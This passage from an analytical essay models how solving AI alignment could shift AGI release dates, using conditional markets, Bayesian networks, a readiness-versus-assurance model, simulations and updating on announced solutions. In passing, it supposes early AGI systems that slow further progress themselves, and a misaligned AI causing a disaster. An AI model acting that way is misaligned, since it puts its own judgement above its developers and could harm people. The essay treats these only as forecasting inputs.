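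It would be misleading to reverse these figures and estimate the chance of early AGI from whether catastrophe is avoided. The same forecaster gave AGI a 9% chance of arriving by 2030. Based on the figures, that chance is 7% in futures that avoid catastrophe and 11% in futures that don't. This could suggest that successful alignment delays AGI, but the forecaster reasoned that later AGI helps alignment succeed.

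### Can betting markets reveal causes?

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that organisations use conditional bets to make decisions. In a decision market, traders bet on an outcome given a particular decision, and get their money back if that decision isn't made. Hanson's example in *Conditional Markets* is whether moving troops would lead to war. One price gives the chance of war if the troops move, another the chance if they stay, and the government compares them. Hanson calls this way of governing "futarchy".

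Conditional markets let traders profit from knowing something useful. Hanson told Open Philanthropy in 2014 that about $1 million would pay for setting up markets on the share price of every public Fortune 500 company, conditional on whether its chief executive left in the next quarter. He hoped these markets would demonstrate the idea, because the decision is clear and its consequences appear fairly soon.

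Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* argues that such prices have the same problems as the vitamin D figures. Suppose traders expect Tesla's share price to be lower if the board dismisses Elon Musk. They may think that dismissing him would harm the company, or that the board would dismiss him only if the company was already in trouble. They may also suspect that a chair who dismissed Musk wanted to hurt him in other ways. The price can therefore reflect what traders would infer from the dismissal as well as what they expect it to cause.

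*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, posted by Anders_H in 2015, had already made this point with an example in which a common cause leads a society governed by futarchy to make the wrong decision.

Letting the market make the decision may not help. Dynomight imagines a market for each of two coins. Traders know that coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, which traders think is 59% likely to be heads. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 for heads, and refund all bets on the other coin.

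Coin A is the better choice on present knowledge, but a trader should pay more for B. If other traders discover that B always lands tails, its price will fall and everyone who bet on it will get a refund. If they discover that it always lands heads, the bet will pay off. Bolton Bailey tried this with real traders, who pushed B's price far above A's although they knew that A was more likely to land heads. A day before the markets closed, Bailey revealed whether B always landed heads or always landed tails, and the closing prices were correct.

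Dynomight then described a version in which the bias can last until the decision. On each day the organisers have a 1 in 30 chance of closing the markets and a 1 in 30 chance of revealing the truth about B. Closing and revelation are equally likely to come first. If B is the higher-priced coin until the truth comes out, a fair price u satisfies:

u = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 + 0.41u)

The 0.41u term is the refund if B turns out to be the tails coin. The price is about 74 cents, well above 59, even just before the organisers flip B without knowing whether it is the tails coin.

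*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* also gives a proof that no change to the payouts can fix this problem in a single conditional market. Traders get their money back whenever the organisers cancel the market, so their beliefs about those cases can't affect what they are willing to pay.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that prices are badly biased in both coin examples. He calls the problem decision selection bias, and says it arises when traders set a price, new information then appears, and the decision depends on that information. He thinks organisations can usually avoid this by letting people with inside information trade, announcing when they will decide, and deciding immediately after trading. If nobody knows in advance the best time to decide, they can run a new market before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options.

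Organisations can also make some decisions at random. *Decision Selection Bias* suggests rolling two dice and, if both show one, flipping a coin to choose the policy. Traders bet on what will happen under each policy if the dice show two ones and the coin picks that policy. Because the coin flip is unrelated to the state of the world, the gap between the two prices estimates the policy's effect. The drawback is that chance makes the decision one time in 36. Hanson has also suggested rejecting a random 5% of the proposals that a market would otherwise approve, which does less harm than sometimes adopting proposals that it would have turned down.

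Nate Soares offered a narrower defense of decision markets in the comments on *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. He agreed that prices are unreliable for options that are unlikely to be chosen, but argued that the top choice could still be right, because a trader whose bid would push an option into first place can no longer count on a refund. Dynomight was not persuaded, and the question remains unsettled.

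Hanson's argument is stronger than Dynomight's when a board controls both a decision and its timing. His remedies help much less with alignment, because no board can decide that researchers will find a solution by 2030. That depends on the difficulty of the problem and on automation and funding, both of which could also bring AGI forward. Dynomight's objection therefore applies in full to a market on whether AGI will arrive by 2032 if alignment is solved by 2030.

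Funders could choose which alignment projects to support by lottery, and traders could bet on the AGI date under each lottery outcome. But if the whole field changes the date by only days or weeks over ten years, as the earlier estimate of capability spillover suggests, one project's effect would be far too small to detect in market prices. Forecasts based on a funding lottery are more useful for outcomes that respond quickly, such as how much research a team completes.

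### Two model questions

Before asking either kind of question, a forecaster must decide whose judgment that alignment is solved will count. A company's announcement is easy to check, but the company has an interest in making it. Careful wording of the question makes the announcement more informative. Manifold's question, for example, requires OpenAI to claim that it already has the techniques, not just that it expects to develop them in time.

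Independent experts are a better source, although they can also be wrong. The London group suggested asking a panel of 15 whether a proposed solution would make transformative AI good for people. Metaculus asks what share of alignment experts surveyed in 2029 will consider the techniques available then sufficient. The forecast fell from 40.6% in September 2025 to 19.8% by June 2026. The earlier figure comes from NMorrison's question page, which listed the Metaculus question as related. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) proposes a standing "resolution council" to judge questions that have no other clear source.

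The condition also needs a reasonable chance of being met. If there is a 1% chance that alignment is solved, forecasts for that case will be cancelled 99 times out of 100, so forecasters have little reason to think hard about them.

A workable conditional question is: "Will the first general AI system appear in 2031 or 2032, given that a panel has accepted an alignment method by the end of 2030?" It could use these rules:

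1. The AGI date is the one on which Metaculus resolves its question about the first general AI system. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the criteria, which require a single system to pass several tests. One is a two-hour conversation using text, images and audio with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine.
2. The organisers name 15 alignment researchers before the question opens, of whom at most five work for AI developers. In December 2030 each votes on whether a published method would make the most capable systems at three named companies follow their developers' instructions reliably during a year of unsupervised work. Twelve votes in favour count as acceptance.
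3. A second question covers the case in which the panel does not accept a method. The organisers score only the question whose condition came true, and cancel both if general AI arrives before 2031.

These rules address reverse causation and the timing bias, but automation could still produce a gap. The organisers can reduce that problem by asking for separate forecasts based on how much AI has sped up research by the end of 2028, excluding futures in which alignment has been solved by then.

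An interventional question needs something that people can actually assign by chance. A suitable one is: "If an AI company gives research teams a model trained with a new alignment method, will they complete at least 20% more work than teams using the same model without it?" It could resolve as follows:

1. Forty teams at the company each list their research tasks for the next three months, with an estimate of how long each would take without AI.
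2. A public lottery gives 20 teams the model trained with the new method. The other 20 use the original version and switch after the three months.
3. An outside evaluator, who doesn't know which team used which model, checks the finished tasks and adds up the estimated hours for those done correctly.
4. The question resolves positively if the first group's total per person is at least 1.2 times the second group's. The organisers cancel it if the company overrides the lottery or if more than five teams drop out.

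## Building a possible solution into a probabilistic forecast

A forecaster can estimate the effect of solving alignment by simulating thousands of possible futures, each with and without a solution, and comparing how often transformative AI arrives by a given year. The forecaster first needs to know whether the starting forecast already accounts for alignment problems, because published forecasts differ on this.

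### Three existing approaches

The simplest approach is to leave slowdowns out. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) explain that the AI Futures Project now forecasts on the assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. They acknowledge that this was unclear before, because their supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns such as government intervention, while some of the forecasters were leaving them out. They now think a full-speed forecast is more informative than one that also includes guesses about how likely various slowdowns are.

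A reader who wants to include a slowdown can add one. If p is the chance of a slowdown, then:

P(AI by year t) = (1 − p) × P(by t at full speed) + p × P(by t with a slowdown)

If transformative AI has a 70% chance of arriving by a given date at full speed and a 30% chance with a slowdown, and the probability of a slowdown is p = 10%, the overall forecast is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66%. The slowdown term can make a large difference, since superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030 in the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario.

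A full-speed forecast still includes some effects of misalignment, because distrust of AI slows research as well as release. The August forecast relies partly on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. In the simplest version, Kokotajlo puts uplift at 2 and expects the excess over 1 to double every five months. He expects the automated coder milestone when uplift reaches 20, so the excess has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028.

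Halstead points out that alignment problems already reduce uplift, so the trend reflects them. A forecaster who adds a separate delay for distrust should therefore check how much of that delay the trend already includes. But Halstead thinks the trend could slow later if coding ability improves faster than alignment and progress becomes "alignment bottlenecked". If the doubling time rose from five to seven months once uplift reached 5, the automated coder would arrive four and a half months later. An alignment solution could prevent that delay.

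The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median AGI date of 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. That assumption excludes a ban lasting the rest of the century, but not a slowdown of ten or twenty years. Panellists who expected such a slowdown had reason to give a later date, but the median alone doesn't show how much delay they allowed for. Adding a slowdown to the panel's forecast could therefore count the same delay twice.

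Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, included slowdowns by multiplying probabilities. They asked whether AI would do most human work for less than $25 an hour by 2043, and divided this into ten requirements. Each probability assumes that the earlier requirements have been met:

| Requirement | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
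| A way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots | 60% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% |
| No derailment by human regulation | 70% |
| No derailment by delay that AI itself causes | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by a severe depression | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Solving alignment would mainly affect the probabilities for regulation and AI-caused delay. AI-caused delay covers early AGI systems that slow further progress themselves, as Salib suggested, or advise people to slow it. If a solution removed both risks, the total probability would rise from 0.4% to 0.6%. A solution probably wouldn't remove all the regulatory risk, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also expect governments to respond to job losses, unrest and threats to national security.

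A common objection to this method is that the requirements are correlated. A world that has met the first five may be unusually good at meeting the sixth. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the example of Nate Silver, who in 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave each a 50% chance, and multiplied them to get about 2%. A candidate who had already survived five stages probably had a better than 50% chance of surviving the sixth.

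They say they avoided this mistake by making each probability conditional on the earlier successes. For example, they expect more regulation in a world that is close to AGI than in one that isn't. They suggest that readers who disagree keep the least likely of a group of correlated requirements and set the others to 100%. For the five technical requirements, this leaves only the 16% for running costs and raises the total from 0.4% to 6%. This correction assumes perfect correlation, which is too strong, but the fifteen-fold difference shows how much the forecast depends on the conditional probabilities.

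Multiplication also reduces every delay to whether it causes a missed deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect that if transformative AGI arrives by 2043, it will most likely arrive near the end of the period, when a small delay could push it past the deadline. They advise anyone who expects it within five or ten years to substantially lower their estimates of the derailment risks. A forecaster with a median of 2030 therefore shouldn't reuse the 70% figure for regulation.

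A causal network can represent delays and correlations directly. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project used this kind of map for debates about AI catastrophe. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Davidmanheim, 2021) described the aim as mapping the main hypotheses and disagreements, then turning the map into software that could help people plan and make decisions. The summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), used published research and discussions with experts to extend an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The project's first software version accepts probability estimates.

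Many risk modellers use Bayesian networks for this purpose. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) defines these as graphs whose nodes are events or states and whose arrows are conditional dependencies. In a network for alignment, arrows would run from "AI automates research" to both "capable system exists" and "alignment evidence accepted", and from those two to "system released". The modeller then only has to estimate the probabilities for each node given the nodes that point to it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) models each of its attack scenarios as a Bayesian network and samples from the network to get results.

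To estimate the effect of a solution, the forecaster deletes the arrows into "alignment evidence accepted", sets that node to "yes", and leaves the probabilities of its causes unchanged. This works only if the arrows represent causes. A network with an arrow from "solution" to "automation" could fit the same probabilities as one with the arrow reversed, but it would wrongly predict that giving researchers a solution makes automation more likely.

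Networks also require many probabilities. A yes-or-no node with three yes-or-no causes needs eight, and one with ten such causes needs 1,024. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, says these networks are good at representing dependencies that simpler models miss, but become difficult to fill in and compute as they grow. A forecaster studying how alignment affects arrival dates can start with a very small network.

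### A small model of readiness and assurance

Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 70% chance that a system capable of the chosen milestone exists by the end of 2033, and a 20% chance that the people who decide on release will by then accept that it is aligned well enough. Let q be the chance that developers wait for this acceptance rather than release the system as soon as it is ready.

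If developers don't follow a release condition, the chance of release by the end of 2033 is 70%. If they do, both things must have happened, and the chance is 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%, assuming that the two dates are independent. The overall forecast is:

P(release by 2033) = (1 − q) × 0.70 + q × 0.14

That gives 56% when q is 0.25 and 67% when q is 0.05. Now suppose that researchers find a solution and everyone who matters accepts it before the system is ready. The release condition no longer delays anything, so the forecast becomes 70% in both cases. In general, an early accepted solution raises the chance of release by year t by:

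q × P(ready by t) × P(not assured by t)

The formula gives the share of futures in which a finished system is held back until someone accepts that it is safe. That share is 14% at q = 0.25 and 2.8% at q = 0.05.

The effect also depends on the year. In the next table, the chances of readiness and assurance by the end of each year are again invented:

| By the end of | Ready | Assured | Released without an early solution (q = 0.25) | Gain at q = 0.25 | Gain at q = 0.05 |
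|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 25% | 3% | 19% | 6 points | 1 point |
| 2030 | 50% | 10% | 39% | 11 points | 2 points |
| 2033 | 70% | 20% | 56% | 14 points | 3 points |
| 2040 | 88% | 50% | 77% | 11 points | 2 points |
| 2050 | 95% | 80% | 90% | 5 points | 1 point |

The gain is small in 2028 because there is probably nothing to release yet, and in 2050 because the evidence has probably arrived anyway. With an early solution, the median release date is the end of 2030. The median is almost two years later without one if q = 0.25, and about four months later if q = 0.05.

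For the first release anywhere in the world, q is the chance that every developer with a capable system waits. If three developers have such a system and each has an independent 60% chance of waiting, q is 0.6³, or about 22%. It would be higher if developers tended to copy each other.

A forecaster should also estimate q specifically for futures in which a system is ready but nobody has accepted that it is aligned. Intense competition could both make systems ready earlier and make developers less willing to wait. If q is 25% across all futures but 10% in these, an early solution raises the 2033 forecast by 5.6 points instead of 14.

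The model so far assumes that developers who wait will do so indefinitely. The delays of 2026 lasted weeks or months, so a time limit is more realistic. Suppose every developer waits, but for at most six months. At the end of 2033, developers could still be holding back only a system finished in the previous six months. If the chance that readiness falls in those months is 2.5%, an early solution adds 2.5% × 0.8, or 2 percentage points, even though q is 1. How long developers are willing to wait can therefore matter more than whether they wait at all.

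### Changes that can reverse the effect

In the basic model, a solution to alignment can only make release earlier. A forecaster can test what could reverse this by adding one complication at a time and keeping everything else unchanged.

Capability spillover adds to the gain. If the chance of readiness rises by five percentage points a year around 2033, a method that also brings readiness forward by five weeks adds half a percentage point to the forecast. At q = 0.05, a spillover of seven months would matter as much as the release condition.

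An alignment tax delays release. If the aligned version of a system takes a year longer to build, the chance that it is ready by 2033 falls from 70% to 65%. At q = 0.25, the solution still raises the forecast from 56% to 65%. At q = 0.05, it lowers the forecast from 67% to 65%, because most developers would have released the unaligned version without waiting. This assumes that all developers build the aligned version, perhaps because a law or their customers require it. If only the developers who would have waited build it, a solution still brings release forward, since they would rather do a year's extra work than wait indefinitely.

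Correlation between the readiness and assurance dates changes the size of the effect but not its direction. The gain is then q times the probability that a system is ready but not assured. With a 70% chance of readiness and a 20% chance of assurance, that probability is between 50% and 70%, so at q = 0.25 the gain is between 12.5 and 17.5 percentage points.

A conditional forecast would exaggerate this effect. If assurance by 2033 happens only in futures where the system is also ready, the chance of release at q = 0.25 is 100% given assurance and 47% without it. That gap is 53 points, while the true effect is 12.5 points.

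Progress on alignment could make release earlier or later through its effect on agreed slowdowns. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an agreed slowdown, which would reduce the chance of readiness by 2033 from 70% to 30%. A full solution that ended the slowdown would remove both this delay and the release condition. Partial progress could instead make a slowdown easier to sustain, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If it raised the chance of a slowdown from 10% to 30% and the chance of assurance by 2033 from 20% to 40%, release by 2033 would become less likely at both values of q.

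A disaster could also stop development before anyone builds the system. A 10% chance of this would lower the chance of readiness from 70% to 63%, and a true solution that prevented the disaster would restore it to 70%. If developers believed a false solution, they might trust earlier systems too much. If that raised the chance of a disaster to 25%, the chance of readiness would fall to 52.5%. At q = 0.05, the disasters would lower the forecast probability of arrival by more than not having to wait would raise it.

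| What the forecaster adds to the basic model | Effect of the alignment result at q = 0.25 | Effect at q = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +14.0 points | +2.8 points |
| Spillover of five weeks | +14.5 | +3.3 |
| A one-year alignment tax on all developers | +9.0 | −2.2 |
| Assurance only where a system is ready | +12.5 | +2.5 |
| A possible slowdown, which a full solution ends | +17.2 | +6.6 |
| A possible slowdown, which partial progress makes more likely | −3.5 | −7.1 |
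| A possible disaster, which a true solution prevents | +19.6 | +9.5 |
| A possible disaster, which a false solution makes more likely | +2.1 | −8.0 |

Each effect compares the forecasts with and without the alignment result, with the same complication in both. Every negative effect involves a solution that is expensive, incomplete or false. Most occur at the lower value of q, where earlier release does little to offset other delays.

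### Running the simulation

Formulas become awkward when several complications apply together. A simulation can handle them all, and a spreadsheet or a short program is enough:

1. Write down the milestone, the deadline and what counts as release. For example, "By the end of 2033, a company gives paying customers access to an AI system that could replace its whole research staff."
2. For each simulated future, draw the shared causes at random. These include how far AI has automated research by the end of 2028 and whether governments or companies agree to slow down.
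3. Draw a readiness date from a full-speed forecast that fits the amount of automation. Add any delay from a slowdown, a war or a shortage of chips.
4. Draw an assurance date that fits the same automation and slowdown. If a finished system could help to solve alignment, let readiness bring the assurance date forward.
5. Draw whether developers follow a release condition, and the longest time they would wait.
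6. Draw whether a disaster stops development, when it happens and how long the stop lasts.
7. Calculate the release date. Without a release condition, it is the readiness date. With one, it is the later of the readiness and assurance dates, but no later than the readiness date plus the longest wait. If a disaster comes first, postpone release until development resumes.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 for 10,000 futures and record the share with release by the deadline.
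9. Run the same 10,000 futures again with an accepted solution on a chosen date, such as 1 January 2029. Move the assurance date to that day wherever it would have been later. Keep the earlier automation as it was, and change readiness, slowdowns and disasters only where the solution itself would change them.
10. Compare the two shares, then do the same for other deadlines and for the median release date.

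Reusing the same random draws in step 9 matters when the effect is small. At q = 0.05 the true effect in the basic model is 2.8 points. With 10,000 futures, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.2 points if both runs use the same draws and about 0.7 if the second run uses new ones.

The forecaster should run the simulation separately for a true solution that is accepted, a false solution that is accepted, and a true solution that nobody accepts. In the last case, step 9 does not change the assurance date, but the solution may still make earlier systems safer or more useful.

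### Which inputs matter, and how much anyone knows about them

Sensitivity analysis means changing one input at a time to see how much the answer moves. Starting from q = 0.25, a 70% chance of readiness and a 20% chance of assurance, a forecaster might try these ranges:

| Input | Range | Effect of an early accepted solution by 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| q | 0.05 to 0.50 | 2.8 to 28 points |
| Chance of readiness | 40% to 90% | 8 to 18 points |
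| Chance of assurance without an early solution | 5% to 40% | 16.6 to 10.5 points |

The choice of q matters most over these ranges, and it has to rest mostly on judgement. The 2026 record is good evidence that leading developers will hold a model back for weeks, but much weaker evidence about whether they would hold back a far more capable one for years. A forecaster who thinks q could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.45, with no reason to favour either end, can use the average of 0.25, because the effect is proportional to q in the basic model. Using the average gives the wrong result if q is high in the futures where readiness comes late, so the simulation should then draw a separate value of q for each future.

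Readiness has the most evidence, including benchmark trends, staff surveys and METR's measurements at Anthropic, but it still depends on judgement. For example, Kokotajlo reported with colleagues in April that he had reduced the length of task he thought an automated coder must handle, at an 80% success rate, from three years of human work to one year because he found Claude Opus 4.6 impressive.

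Forecasters also adjust for what their models leave out. Halstead's model gave the automated coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident, partly because of unknown factors, and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland had made a similar adjustment to an earlier model, which gave a median of December 2028 for a slightly more capable system. He moved the median to 2030, and in August 2026 he still thought that looked more accurate.

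By November, their forecasts had moved sharply in the other direction. In a post that thezvi quotes, Lifland said his median for a superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027. The methods he and his colleagues used for the November forecast gave medians or central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest date came from keeping only the runs of their existing model that matched METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress. The latest came from extrapolating from staff reports of their own productivity.

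A change in the readiness forecast can affect the release forecast more than a solution to alignment does. At q = 0.25, raising the chance of readiness by 2033 from 70% to 90% raises the release forecast from 56% to 72%, even with alignment unsolved. That 16-point gain is larger than the 14-point gain from an early accepted solution in the basic model. News about capabilities should often change a release forecast as much as news about alignment does.

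Forecasters have to estimate the assurance date almost entirely by judgement, because developers have approved many models but never one that could do all the work of its own reviewers. Forecasts of whether people will solve alignment before AGI help only partly, because executives may accept less than a full solution or reject a real one.

RLHF provides some evidence about spillover, though a new method could be very different. Theory and experiments help explain when competitors slow down, but they give no reliable probability that competitors will do so, and the Plan A estimate of 5–20% for an agreement is also a judgement. Wars and pandemics have historical records, but there is no record of misaligned AI causing a disaster large enough to stop development, so forecasters should try a wide range of estimates for that risk.

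If the sign of the result changes within a reasonable range of inputs, the forecaster should publish that range and say which input causes the change. In the alignment tax example with q = 0.05, the sign changes when the tax exceeds about seven months. Someone who disagrees with the forecast can then argue about the length of the tax instead of the final date.

### Updating on an announced solution

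The simulation assumes that someone has found a solution, but a forecaster will first see an announcement, which may be false. Suppose that before the announcement there was a 2% chance that a particular company had solved alignment. If it had, there was a 90% chance that it would announce a solution, compared with an 8% chance, through error or exaggeration, if it hadn't. These numbers are also illustrative.

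In 1,000 such cases, 20 companies have a solution and 18 of those announce it. Of the 980 that don't have one, about 78 make a false announcement. Only 18 of the 96 announcements are true, so the chance that this one is true is about 19%. By Bayes' rule:

P(true | announced) = (0.02 × 0.90) ÷ (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.08) = 0.187

The announcement raises the probability of a solution about ninefold, but the claim is still probably false. Most of the doubt comes from the 8% chance that a company without a solution would announce one. If that chance were only 2%, the claim would be about 48% likely to be true. The chance should be set higher for a company that has retracted earlier claims, or that needs good news before selling shares, than for one that has nothing to gain.

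A false announcement may still lead to release if the decision-makers believe it. If they accept 90% of true solutions and 50% of false ones, the chance that they accept this one is 0.187 × 0.9 + 0.813 × 0.5, or about 57%. Only 29% of the solutions they accept would be true. In the basic model with q = 0.25, acceptance before the system is ready raises the 2033 forecast from 56% to 70%. The announcement therefore raises the forecast to about 64%, even though the claim is 81% likely to be false.

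A forecast of the release date should use the probability that people will accept a proposed alignment solution as correct, while a forecast of whether the released system will be safe should use the probability that the solution is correct. A forecast of transformative AI needs both, because a failure after release could delay the system's effect on the economy.

The news can also change the readiness forecast. If the company says its own AI agents found the method, automated research may be further advanced than outsiders thought. Suppose this raises the chance of readiness by 2033 from 70% to 75%. The release forecast at q = 0.25 rises from 56% to about 69%, instead of 64%. The extra five points belong in the forecast, but they come from the evidence about automated research rather than from solving alignment.

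Independent tests can then better separate true claims from false ones. Suppose an outside panel approves 80% of true solutions and 10% of false ones. Its approval would raise the chance that the claim is true from 19% to 65%, and its rejection would lower the chance to 5%. A panel that only repeats the company's own tests might approve 50% of false solutions instead of 10%. Its approval would then raise the chance to only 27%, though that might still persuade a board to release the system.
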